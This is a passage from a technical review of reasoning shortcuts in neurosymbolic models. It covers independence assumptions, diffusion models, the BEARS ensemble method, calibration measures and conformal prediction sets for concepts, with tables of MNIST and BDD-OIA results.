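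The same researchers also trained a more expressive network, which did worse. It had four outputs, one for each configuration, so it could represent any distribution over them. It assigned most of the probability to a single output, whichever of the three permitted configurations it was shown. The cause is the gradient effect described in the previous section, in which the candidate that starts out most probable gains the most. Zombori and colleagues had proved this "winner-take-all" effect in 2024 for a network with one linear layer and observed it in deeper ones.

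Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires trace the bias reported in the 2024 paper to its loss. The standard loss for this task has one term for examples that obey the rule and another for those that break it, and the 2024 analysis used only the first. When they dropped the examples that break the rule, their independent networks also failed, predicting "both off" for every pair, even when both lights were on. On this account, the bias came from incomplete training data rather than from independence.

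Their second argument is that a probabilistic logic language such as DeepProbLog can build any distribution from independent random choices and deterministic rules. In the example with three readings, a programmer could add a hidden three-way choice and let the rules derive both digits from it, which would make the digits dependent even though the random choices remain independent. They concede that systems with a fixed, finite vocabulary cannot represent every distribution this way.

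Theory also gives a reason to process inputs separately. Marconato and colleagues' survey describes a theorem that Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 for models that apply the same network to each of k inputs on its own. If any two different rows of identical concepts, such as (3, 3) and (7, 7), have different labels, the concept error shrinks towards zero with the label error, at worst like its k-th root. Addition meets this condition, but XOR doesn't, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same label.

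### Where the two sides differ

Much of the dispute can be resolved by checking whether the task has shortcuts. The traffic-light task has none when it includes pairs that break the rule. Only having both lights on breaks it, so both images in such a pair must be 1s, and a model can learn from them what a 1 looks like. In a permitted pair that contains a 1, the other image must then be a 0. The sceptics showed that independent models can learn the right concepts when the labels determine them, whereas the 2025 theorem is about tasks in which the labels don't. Incomplete training data cannot explain the XOR MNIST result, because the models saw both labels.

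The two sides agree about the mathematics of expressive power. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that hidden choices let DeepProbLog represent dependent concepts, but they consider that a program with such additions no longer makes the independence assumption. Benchmarks supply a fixed program, and researchers usually run it without additions. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), a group that met at a French workshop in October 2026, take a similar view in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They call independence a modelling choice and say that the results on shortcuts apply only to models that assume it. They name several families of models, such as those based on Markov logic, in which concepts can depend on each other directly.

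What remains open is how much one gains in practice by dropping the assumption. The 2025 experiments compared an independent model with two that can express dependence. The joint model has one output per combination, and the autoregressive model predicts the second digit after seeing its own prediction for the first. Van Krieken and colleagues trained each of them with the usual loss and with a uniform target, which asks for equal probability on all combinations that have the correct label. The values are averages over 20 runs, in percent:

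| Model and training | Concept accuracy, traffic lights | Concept ECE, traffic lights | Concept ECE, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual loss | 99.9 | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| Joint, usual loss | 69.3 | 29.7 | 45.0 |
| Joint, uniform target | 75.7 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, usual loss | 99.9 | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, uniform target | 88.8 | 15.0 | 10.2 |

With the usual loss, the expressive models were about as overconfident on XOR as the independent one. They became uncertain only when the training objective rewarded uncertainty. On traffic lights, the same objective lowered the autoregressive model's concept accuracy from 99.9 to 88.8 percent, because it spreads probability over all concept combinations with the right label, including those that the rest of the training data rule out. It raised the joint model's concept accuracy, but only from 69.3 to 75.7 percent. No combination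 of model and objective was best on both tasks. In most tasks with shortcuts, a model that assumes independence cannot be aware of them. Removing the assumption makes awareness possible but does not guarantee it.

### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), from the same Edinburgh group, presents a model that expresses dependence between concepts while keeping computation efficient. The model starts with all concepts masked and reveals them step by step. At each step, a network predicts the remaining concepts independently of each other, given the input and the concepts revealed so far. Because later predictions can depend on earlier ones, the concepts in the finished combinations can be dependent. Suppose the model first reveals the 2 in the example above and reads it as 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. It can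 then read the other digit as 3, 2 or 1, respectively.

Since training supplies only labels, the model has to generate its own examples of concepts. It samples a combination that fits the correct label, masks part of it and learns to restore what is missing. A second term in the objective rewards predictions from which the rules derive the right label. A third rewards entropy, so that the samples cover more than one of the combinations that fit. Van Krieken and colleagues tried two versions of this term. The conditional version measures entropy only among combinations with the correct label, which requires going through them by brute force or with a compiled circuit. The unconditional version ignores the label and takes less computation. To predict a label, the model samples several combinations, applies the rules to each and takes a majority vote.

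The added flexibility did not reduce accuracy on two tasks chosen for their size. The first task, adding two 15-digit numbers, has no shortcuts. The diffusion model got 77.3 percent of the sums right, in the range of the best earlier methods. The second task is to predict a weight for every cell of a map and then find a path across it with the lowest total weight. The model found such a path on 97.4 percent of 30 × 30 maps, compared with 93.7 percent for the best earlier method.

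The results on tasks with shortcuts, again in percent, bear more directly on uncertainty:

| Task | Method | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 69.4 |
| MNIST-Half | Semantic Loss | 99.6 | 42.9 | 70.6 |
| MNIST-Half | Diffusion, conditional entropy | 99.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 |
| MNIST-Half | Diffusion, unconditional entropy | 99.1 | 79.4 | 37.9 |
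| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 81.0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 97.4 | 0.3 | 82.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Diffusion, conditional entropy | 98.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Diffusion, unconditional entropy | 97.5 | 0.4 | 20.9 |

The independent models score 42.8 and 42.9 percent on MNIST-Half. If every pair of different digits occurs in both orders, 3/7 of all digits, or 42.9 percent, are a 0 or a 1. The models evidently classify the 0s and 1s correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 incorrectly.

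The diffusion model's higher concept accuracy is harder to interpret because it is not far above what random picking would give. Picking one of the three label-perfect readings at random would give 61.9 percent on average, compared with the model's 71.2 percent. On MNIST-EvenOdd, picking at random among the six candidates for each digit would give 16.7 percent, compared with the model's 20.3 percent. Most of the gain over the independent models comes from no longer committing to a wrong reading.

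The calibration results are the stronger evidence, although they depend heavily on the entropy term. The conditional version of the term brought concept ECE below 5 percent on both tasks, while the unconditional version had higher concept accuracy on MNIST-Half but much worse calibration. The baselines' ECE values on MNIST-Half look too high, because under the formula given earlier, a fully confident model with 42.8 percent accuracy has an ECE of 57.2 percent, not 69.4. The order of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the exact differences between them.

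Van Krieken and colleagues also tried taking the most frequent value of each digit separately and then applying the rules, instead of voting on complete combinations. With the conditional version, label accuracy fell from 99.1 to 60.2 percent on MNIST-Half and from 98.7 to 25.1 percent on MNIST-EvenOdd. The sampled digits depend on each other, and choosing each one separately ignores that dependence, as in the table of nine sums.

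On the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA, the gains were smaller. Concept ECE fell from 38.9 percent for DeepProbLog to 18.9, and the F1 score for concepts rose from 10.4 to 18.5, while the score for driving actions fell from 63.7 to 61.7. (These scores come from metric code that the group had corrected, so they may not be comparable with the 2023 figures quoted earlier.)

The weight of the entropy term needs tuning. Van Krieken and colleagues report that high values slow training considerably and low values can leave the model uncalibrated. They searched for a value that balanced calibration against accuracy. Measuring concept calibration in such a search requires concept annotations, which most applications lack.

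A test by another group gave mixed results for diffusion models. In *Moose*, Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise concepts with the help of ontologies, which are formal hierarchies of classes and relations. In one task, they gave the model the fact that two digits differed by two, along with a few others, such as whether a digit was prime. An independent model identified 96.1 percent of the digits, while two versions of the diffusion model identified 62.7 and 60.1 percent. On images of pizzas with unfamiliar combinations of toppings, one version of the diffusion model scored 72.2 percent and the independent model 68.1 percent. Mashkova and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are better calibrated when the rules leave the concepts ambiguous, as the theory predicts.

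### Reading entropy in an independent model

Because of the bound on sums, an independent model that is confident of the correct sum must also be confident of its digits. Its low concept entropy is therefore not evidence that the images and labels support those digits. On XOR MNIST, the 9 models with correct digits and the 11 with swapped ones were about equally certain. Low entropy would be more informative in a model that could be uncertain about concepts without losing label accuracy, and whose training favored that uncertainty.

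High entropy can also mislead when a rule leaves some concepts unconstrained. With independent concepts, the driving rule gives "stop" the probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r), where p is the probability of a pedestrian and r that of a red light. Once r equals 1, p no longer affects the probability of "stop", so training on that image does not change p. A pedestrian probability of 50 percent may then come from the network's initial weights or from training on other images, rather than from an ambiguity the model has detected between pedestrians and red lights.

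## Controlled experiments: measured overconfidence and the effect of ensembles

A single independent model must be confident in its digits to be confident in their sum, but an ensemble of such models can be confident in the sum while remaining uncertain about the digits. If one network reads a 2 as 3 and another reads it as 4, each can still get every training sum right, while the average of their predictions is uncertain about the digit. The BEARS paper, which Marconato and colleagues presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2024, tests this idea and contains the first systematic measurement of how confident neuro-symbolic predictors are in the concepts that shortcuts affect.

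### Design of the study

Marconato and colleagues worked with DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. They ran each architecture alone, with BEARS and with four established methods for reducing overconfidence, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Test examples with unseen digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
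| MNIST-Half | 2,940 | 420 | 1,080 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 6,720 | 960 | 5,040 |
| Kandinsky patterns | 4,000 | 1,000 | none |
| BDD-OIA | 16,000 | 4,500 | none |

Kandinsky patterns are synthetic images of simple shapes. Each example has three figures, and each figure contains three objects that vary in colour (red, blue or yellow) and shape (square, circle or triangle). The first two figures share a pattern, such as "all colours differ", and the model must predict whether the third figure has it too. The rules depend only on whether the colours or shapes are all the same, all different or two of a kind. A model can therefore permute the colour labels, permute the shape labels and swap colour with shape, which gives 3! × 3! × 2 = 72 one-to-one solutions.

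Marconato and colleagues tested all three architectures only on the digit tasks. On BDD-OIA, they tested DeepProbLog alone, because it is the only one of the three that guarantees predictions that follow the safety rules. They used the Kandinsky patterns for a separate experiment on choosing annotations.

### Calibrated labels, overconfident concepts

On MNIST-Half, the unmodified models got 98 to 99 percent of the sums right and 42 to 43 percent of the digits. Their label ECE was 0.01 or 0.02, while concept ECE was 0.69 for DeepProbLog, 0.71 for the Semantic Loss and 0.70 for Logic Tensor Networks. Someone who monitored only label confidence would see a well-calibrated model and have no reason to suspect a shortcut.

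These concept ECE values look too high, because a fully confident model with the same digit accuracy would score 0.57. DeepProbLog's label accuracy of 98 percent and label ECE of 0.02 imply an average confidence of at least 0.96 in the sums, and by the bound in the previous section, its confidence in each digit is at least as high. Being 0.04 short of full confidence could raise the ECE to 0.61 at most, which is not enough to explain the gap.

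The accuracy is the share of individual digits for which the most probable value is correct. For the ECE, the paper's appendix describes "stacking" the predictions for both digits into one list, then sorting them into bins by predicted probability. The ECE cannot exceed 0.61 if the list holds only the probability of each digit's most probable value, and a fully confident model would score only about 0.23 if it holds the probabilities of all five possible values. Neither reading gives 0.69, and the appendix does not explain the discrepancy.

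Van Krieken and colleagues re-evaluated the five runs to more decimal places in 2025 and found the same gap, so rounding is not the cause either. The sums alone still show that the overconfidence is severe, since the models are on average at least 96 percent confident in digit predictions that are wrong more than half the time.

### Four established methods

All four established methods replace a single prediction with an average over several. They differ in where the variation comes from.

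Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time. The model processes the same image 30 times, with different neurons switched off each time, and averages the 30 concept predictions. If the predictions depend heavily on particular neurons, they vary and the average becomes less confident.

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and measures how sharply the label loss curves around its weights. It then replaces the weights with a normal distribution centred on their trained values, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it curves sharply. The model draws 30 sets of weights from this distribution and averages their predictions. Marconato and colleagues applied the method only to the layer that outputs the concepts.

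The network in a probabilistic concept bottleneck model outputs a mean and a spread for each concept, so uncertainty is part of its output. These define a normal distribution, and the model averages over samples from it. Developers usually train such models with concept annotations. These experiments used none, so the training signal came from the labels and a weak penalty that keeps the distributions close to a standard normal.

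A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. The version in the study also encouraged the networks to differ, but without regard to the rules.

Dropout and the Laplace approximation sample networks near one trained solution, where there are usually no other shortcuts. To get from the MNIST-Half reading 3, 2, 3 to the reading 4, 1, 2, a network must change how it reads all three digits together. If it changes only one, the sums come out wrong and the loss is high. Small changes to the weights therefore tend to produce the same reading, and changes large enough to reach the other reading would also produce many networks that get the sums wrong. A probabilistic bottleneck has a similar problem, because its distributions vary around the concepts that one network has learned.

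The networks in a deep ensemble can learn different shortcuts because each starts from different initial weights. But training doesn't reward them for differing, and several may learn to interpret the concepts in the same way. Their combined prediction would then be as confident as each network's own.

### The BEARS objective

BEARS adds a reward for disagreeing about concepts. It trains the networks one after another, and the t-th network maximises

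log pₜ(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(pₜ(C | x) ‖ p̄ₜ(C | x)) + γ₂ · H(pₜ(C | x)),

averaged over the training set. Here pₜ is the prediction of the new network, and p̄ₜ is the average prediction of the first t networks, including the new one. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the two added terms.

The first term is the usual log-likelihood of the correct label. It keeps each network accurate on the task.

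The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log (p(c) / q(c)).

Suppose the first network classifies a 2 as a 3 with certainty. If the second does the same, its prediction equals the average of the two, and the divergence is zero. If it classifies the 2 as a 4 with certainty, the average gives each value probability one half, and the divergence is log 2, or 1 bit. With t networks, the average includes the new network's prediction with weight 1/t, so the divergence cannot exceed log t.

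The limit keeps the reward for disagreement finite, while the penalty for a wrong label can grow without bound. A network that misclassified the 0 in MNIST-Half would also disagree with the others, but it would get sums wrong. With a suitable γ₁, the networks therefore differ mainly where the rules allow different concept predictions to give the correct label.

The third term rewards entropy within the new network. It had a negligible effect on the digit tasks, where Marconato and colleagues set γ₂ to zero. On BDD-OIA, however, the divergence alone did not produce enough different shortcuts.

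The two added terms come from an identity for the entropy of an average. With K networks,

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σᵢ [KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) + H(pᵢ)].

An ensemble can thus be uncertain because its members disagree, because each member is uncertain, or both. Independent models lose label accuracy when they are individually uncertain, so disagreement adds uncertainty with less loss of accuracy. Marconato and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble can reach the maximum-entropy target described earlier, and that it needs at most one member per label-perfect map.

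That number is manageable for the digits, but for BDD-OIA the paper's count is roughly 10⁹⁰³ solutions, and the ensemble had 20 members (five for the other datasets). The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for the driving task, where the method relies on a small sample of shortcuts being varied enough.

BEARS needs no concept annotations, even for tuning. Marconato and colleagues chose the weights by looking for low label loss and high diversity. They report that the members converge on one shortcut if the weights are too small, and differ but solve the task badly if the weights are too large. The method's main drawback is the computation it requires. Training the fifth network on MNIST-Half took about 6.6 times as long per batch as training plain DeepProbLog, and training the other four networks takes additional time.

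### Results on the digit tasks

On MNIST-Half, BEARS lowered the concept ECE far more than any other method:

| Method | DeepProbLog, label ECE | DeepProbLog, concept ECE | Semantic Loss, label ECE | Semantic Loss, concept ECE | Logic Tensor Networks, label ECE | Logic Tensor Networks, concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
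| Laplace approximation | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| BEARS | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The comparison between deep ensembles and BEARS is the most informative because both average five networks. For DeepProbLog, the deep ensemble reduced the concept ECE by 0.05 and BEARS by 0.32. Averaging is evidently not enough unless the networks have learned different concepts.

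The Laplace approximation came second for two of the architectures, but its extra uncertainty was less selective. With Logic Tensor Networks it raised the label ECE from 0.02 to 0.14. According to the appendix, it also had trouble keeping the entropy low for the digit 0, which no shortcut affects.

BEARS worsened the calibration of DeepProbLog's labels, raising their ECE from 0.02 to 0.09. The ensemble got 99 percent of the sums right with an average confidence of about 90 percent, so almost all of this error must be underconfidence. A likely reason is that some members spread probability over several readings of the concepts, which lowers label confidence in a model that treats concepts as independent. The label ECE of the Semantic Loss models stayed at 0.01, probably because a small additional network, rather than the rules, turns their concept scores into a label.

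The results on MNIST-EvenOdd point the same way, although two of the architectures had not fully learned the task:

| Architecture | Sums right, alone | Sums right, BEARS | Concept ECE, alone | Concept ECE, deep ensemble | Concept ECE, BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71% | 93% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Semantic Loss | 97% | 99% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 70% | 89% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

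BEARS also improved label accuracy here. DeepProbLog got 93 percent of the sums right with BEARS but only 76 percent with deep ensembles, so most of the gain comes from training the ensemble members to disagree rather than from averaging their predictions. BEARS hardly helped with the digits. With it, DeepProbLog got about 5 percent of them right, and the accuracy of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 28 to 22 percent.

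On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog with BEARS had a concept ECE of 36.8 percent when re-evaluated. Of the two neurosymbolic diffusion models described in the previous section, only the one with conditional entropy improved on that result.

### Unseen digit pairs

Marconato and colleagues also tested the models on pairs that never occur in training, such as 1 + 3 or 2 + 2. Label accuracy on MNIST-Half fell to 6 percent for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks and to 1 percent for the Semantic Loss.

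The shortcuts explain these numbers almost exactly. A model that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, gets only 1 + 1 right among the 18 unseen pairs, counting both orders. That is an accuracy of 5.6 percent, and DeepProbLog's re-evaluated accuracy is 5.8 percent. The Semantic Loss models probably miss this pair too because the answer 2 never occurs in training, so their label network has not learned to output it.

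Before the change, the models were almost certain of these wrong answers:

| Architecture | Label ECE, alone | Label ECE, BEARS | Concept ECE, alone | Concept ECE, BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

BEARS left the accuracy almost unchanged but removed much of the confidence. Networks that give the same answer for every training sum can give different answers for a new one. For two images of a 2, one shortcut gives 3 + 3 = 6 and the other gives 4 + 4 = 8. The ensemble's uncertainty about the digits therefore has little effect on familiar sums, but it makes the answer uncertain when the shortcut starts to cause errors. This may be the most practical benefit of BEARS for a user who sees only labels.

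The effect is weaker for the Semantic Loss, whose label ECE remains at 0.75. Its label networks can output 6 or 5 for a new pair without adding the digits, so different concepts don't necessarily lead to different outputs.

### Driving scenes

The BEARS paper reports that BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's concept ECE on BDD-OIA from 0.84 to 0.58. Probabilistic bottlenecks reduced it to 0.68, deep ensembles to 0.79 and Monte Carlo dropout to 0.83, while the Laplace approximation raised it to 0.85.

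These values are out of date, because van Krieken and colleagues recalculated them from the original runs with the corrected metric code mentioned earlier. In percent:

| Measure | DeepProbLog, 2024 | With BEARS, 2024 | DeepProbLog, corrected | With BEARS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for actions | 72 | 70 | 63.7 | 60.8 |
| F1 score for concepts | 34 | 42 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| Concept ECE | 84 | 58 | 38.9 | 16.0 |

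The correction strengthens the case for BEARS, which now reduces the concept ECE by more than half instead of by less than a third. The corrected results also show worse concept predictions. Even with BEARS, the F1 score is 19.3, so the model recognises few of the 21 concepts reliably. The corrected table does not include the four established methods, so their ranking on real images still comes from the faulty code.

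On these scenes, BEARS did slightly better than the diffusion model on both concept measures and slightly worse on the actions.

Some of the uncertainty on real images may be unrelated to shortcuts. Some objects are small, dark or partly hidden, and different networks will give different predictions for them even if they have learned the same concepts. The ECE does not separate this uncertainty from uncertainty about what a concept means.

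### Choosing what to annotate

If a model's uncertainty shows which concepts its labels leave undetermined, it could also show which annotations are worth collecting. Marconato and colleagues tested this on the Kandinsky patterns with DeepProbLog. They began with annotations for ten red squares because the model could not learn the task without any. With these annotations, the model solved the task through a shortcut.

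In each round, the model computed the entropy over the nine combinations of shape and colour for every object in the training set. The ten objects with the highest entropy were then annotated with their shape and colour, and training continued. One comparison model followed the same procedure without BEARS, and another was given annotations for ten random objects per round.

With BEARS, the model identified more than 90 percent of the concepts correctly after 50 queries. Without BEARS, choosing queries by entropy was no better than choosing them at random, as one would expect if a model is confident in its wrong concepts. Both levelled off at around 75 percent.

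However, choosing better objects to annotate may not have caused the whole gain. Fifty random objects almost certainly include every colour and every shape, enough to rule out all 72 one-to-one solutions except the correct one. The random annotations were therefore sufficient to identify the correct solution, yet the model trained on them reached only 75 percent. The model with BEARS differed in more than its annotations. It was an ensemble whose members were trained to disagree, and its loss weighted the annotations differently. Separating these effects would require giving BEARS random annotations or training plain DeepProbLog on the objects that BEARS selected.

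How a model uses its annotations can matter as much as which ones it gets. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tests a method that classifies concepts using prototypes, or typical examples. On MNIST-EvenOdd and a Kandinsky task, the method uses only one randomly chosen annotated image per concept class. On BDD-OIA, its concept F1 score was more than twice the best baseline's. The method is designed to avoid shortcuts rather than signal them, so it is an alternative to BEARS only where a few annotations are available.

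### What a lower ECE shows

BEARS lowered ECE on MNIST-Half without improving concept accuracy. DeepProbLog got 43 percent of the digits right with and without it, so the entire drop in ECE comes from lower confidence, which the method is designed to produce.

The ECE can even be zero when confidence doesn't distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. Suppose a model classifies every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 incorrectly, and its confidence is set to 0.43 for all images. Every prediction then falls into the same bin, where the accuracy is also 43 percent, so the ECE is zero.

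A shortcut-aware model can score worse. Suppose it is certain of 0 and 1 and spreads its probability almost evenly over the three candidates for each of the other digits, but slightly favours a wrong one. Four sevenths of the test digits are a 2, 3 or 4, so its ECE is about 4/7 × 1/3 = 0.19. If an ensemble of five confident networks also had a wrong top guess for each of these digits, its ECE would be at least 4/7 × 2/5 = 0.23, because at least two of the five networks must agree on one of the three candidates.

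By this standard, 0.37 is still high. If the figure is a correct ECE and the ensemble is certain of 0 and 1, then for the other digits the ensemble gives a wrong value an average probability of about 0.65. A user who distrusts only predictions below 50 percent would accept many of these wrong predictions. The result on MNIST-EvenOdd is better, since an ECE of 0.25 and an accuracy of 5 percent imply an average confidence of at most 0.30.

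Some of these weaknesses were known before anyone applied the ECE to concepts. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) criticises the measure for not treating classes separately and for considering only a model's top prediction. When a model has learned a shortcut, pooling the digits hides whether it is uncertain about the right ones, and considering only the top prediction hides whether it gives the true digit any probability. For an image of a 2, one model might give 0.4 to 3 and 0.3 each to 2 and 4, while another gives 0.4 to 3 and 0.3 each to 0 and 1. Both contribute equally to the ECE, but only the first gives the correct digit any probability.

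Marconato and colleagues therefore also report the entropy for each digit. With BEARS it was low for 0 and high for 2, 3 and 4, which is better evidence of awareness than the ECE. (It was also high for 1, although the training sums determine that digit.)

Later experiments show that an ensemble can give uncertain predictions even for concepts that the labels determine. In the merged-label task described earlier, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf measured the ECE separately for the digit 0, which has its own label, and for the digits that share one. With a more aggressive setting of BEARS, label accuracy fell to 67.8 percent, and the ECE was 0.185 on the confusable digits and 0.656 on the 0. The average entropy on the confusable digits rose to 1.65. An even spread over the right candidates would give 0.94, and an even spread over all six digits would give 1.79. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf attribute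 the results to the pressure on ensemble members to disagree about every concept, including those with only one possible value given the label.

Mashkova and colleagues found low ECE at very different levels of accuracy. They combined their ontology-based method with a five-network variant of BEARS and tested it on three MNIST tasks. The ECE was 3.9, 4.0 and 5.6 percent, while digit accuracy was 50.1, 76.5 and 89.2 percent. On the first task, the model's probabilities were close to its accuracy on average, even though it misidentified half the digits. On pizzas with unfamiliar combinations of toppings, the variant's accuracy was 68.6 percent, and its ECE rose to 28.2 percent.

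## Conformal prediction for concepts: how the sets are built and what a shortcut does to them

Conformal prediction uses a trained model's probabilities to build a set of possible digits for each image, such as {2, 3, 4}. The expected calibration error cannot provide this information because it is a single figure for the whole test set. Conformal prediction also guarantees the sets' average coverage, however wrong the model's probabilities are. A reasoning shortcut therefore leaves the guarantee intact but makes the sets larger, sometimes so large that they contain every possible value.

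### Building a set for one concept

The usual form of the method, split conformal prediction, needs n calibration examples, which are inputs with annotated concepts that developers did not use for training. (The original form needed no separate examples but had to retrain the model many times for each new input, as Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) explain in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*.) Bortolotti and colleagues apply it to a single concept as follows:

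1. Choose an error allowance β, such as 0.1 for a coverage of 90 percent. (The letters α and β here stand for error allowances, not for maps and rules as before.)
2. For each calibration example, compute the score of the true value, s = −log p(true value | x). With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 gives a score of 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up.
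4. For a new image, include every value whose score is at most q:

Γ(x) = {c : −log p(c | x) ≤ q}.

With 99 calibration examples and β = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 1.6, the set for a new image contains every digit with a probability of at least 0.2.

The guarantee is that the set contains the true value c* with probability at least 1 − β:

P(c* ∈ Γ(x)) ≥ 1 − β.

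The proof assumes that the new example comes from the same source as the 99 calibration examples. The score of its true value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The formula contains n + 1 instead of n because the ranking includes the new example. This correction matters most when there are few examples. An allowance of 0.05 requires at least 19 calibration examples, because with fewer the position in step 3 exceeds n and the set has to include every possible value.

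The coverage guarantee requires the calibration and test examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition. In 2024, Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues pointed out that adversarial attacks, which alter inputs to mislead a model, violate it and often reduce coverage significantly. Bortolotti and colleagues note that developers also violate it, less obviously, when they calibrate on the same images they used to decide when to stop training. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all inputs, so coverage can be much lower for a rare concept.

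Unlike BEARS, conformal sets for concepts require concept annotations. An engineer with annotated calibration examples could also detect a shortcut directly by checking how many of the annotated concepts the model gets right. The sets add a list of candidate concepts for each new, unannotated image.

### How confident errors raise the threshold

Suppose a digit classifier labels every 3 as a 2. On an image of a 3, it assigns nearly all the probability to 2 and about 0.000001 to each of the other nine digits. The score of the true value is then −log 0.000001, or about 13.8. On an image the model classifies correctly, the score is practically zero.

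Suppose there are 99 calibration images and the allowance is 0.05, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score. If the model misreads four of the images, the other 95 have scores near zero, and so the threshold is near zero too. Each new image gets a set with one digit. If the model misreads a fifth image, the 95th lowest score is 13.8. The set then includes every digit with a probability of at least 0.000001, which is all ten. In a real network the small probabilities vary, so the change is less abrupt and a few values may stay out. But once errors clearly exceed the allowance, the threshold has to be high enough to admit the true digit in most of the misread images, so it also admits nearly every other digit.

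A shortcut that affects fewer images than the allowance does not enlarge the sets, because the model's wrong readings use up only part of that allowance. A shortcut that affects more images enlarges the sets for every image, because they all share one threshold. An image of a 0 that the model reads correctly then gets the same set of all ten digits as an image of a 3. The sets show that the model makes many confident mistakes, but not which digits it confuses.

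A shortcut-aware model instead produces sets that coincide with the confusion sets. If it gives each of three candidates a probability of 1/3, the score of the true value is log 3, or about 1.1. With that threshold, the set contains exactly the three candidates, since no other value reaches a probability of 1/3. For a 0 in MNIST-Half, which such a model recognises with certainty, the set contains only the 0.

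A simple bound from Ledaguenel and colleagues explains the difference. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 1/t values can have a probability of t or more. A threshold of 1.1 corresponds to t = 1/3 and allows at most three values. A threshold of 13.8 corresponds to t of one in a million, so the bound does not limit a set drawn from ten digits. The confident classifier's sets are no more informative than sets built from random scores, which, they observe, would contain on average a share 1 − α of all possible outputs, or nine of the ten digits at 90 percent coverage.

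By the same calculation, the size of an ensemble's sets depends on whether its average prediction gives the true value more than a negligible probability. Suppose five confident networks disagree about an image of a 3, but none predicts a 3. Their average prediction is uncertain, which lowers the ECE, but the true digit still has a probability of about 0.000001 and a score of 13.8. If one of the five predicts a 3, the true digit has a probability of 0.2 and a score of 1.6, and a set with that threshold contains at most five digits.

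### Several concepts at once

Most tasks have more than one concept. One could treat each combination of concept values as a single value and calibrate on the combinations, but this requires examples with every concept annotated. Bortolotti and colleagues instead build a set for each concept separately, then form the *product set*, which contains every combination of values from those sets. If the set for the first digit is {2, 3, 4} and the set for the second is {1, 2, 3}, the product set contains nine pairs.

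The product set misses the true combination if any of its k component sets misses the true value. The probability of at least one miss is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, so giving each concept an allowance of β/k keeps the total at or below β. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. It holds even if the errors depend on each other. (Bortolotti and colleagues list conditional independence among the assumptions of the product construction, but their proof uses only the sum.)

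The product set grows with the number of concepts because each concept gets a smaller allowance, which raises its threshold, and because the sizes of the component sets multiply. For the 21 yes-or-no concepts of BDD-OIA, a total allowance of 0.1 leaves less than 0.005 for each concept. Calibration then needs at least 209 annotated frames. If the model is confidently wrong about a concept in one frame in a hundred, both "yes" and "no" are likely to remain in the set for that concept. Ten such concepts produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

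This count overstates how much a user would have to read, since the same information could be shown as a list of ten undecided concepts. But a computer that checks combinations against the rules one by one has to check all of them. Bortolotti and colleagues name BDD-OIA as a case where this becomes a bottleneck, but it is not among the eight datasets they tested on.

### From label sets to joint revision

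The first conformal methods for neuro-symbolic models, proposed by Ledaguenel and colleagues, build sets for a classifier's final output rather than product sets of concepts. The classifier comes with rules that determine which combinations of classes are possible. *Semantic filtering* builds an ordinary set and removes the combinations that violate the rules, such as a traffic light that is red and green at once. It takes little computation and preserves the guarantee as long as the true answers obey the rules. *Semantic conditioning* sets the probability of the forbidden combinations to zero and rescales the rest before computing the scores. It suits models trained with the same conditioning, whose original probabilities may be uninformative, but in general it takes much more computation. The paper has no experiments.

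Neither technique gives any guarantee for intermediate concepts. Filtering pairs of digits would not help either, because addition rules out no pair until something is known about the sum.

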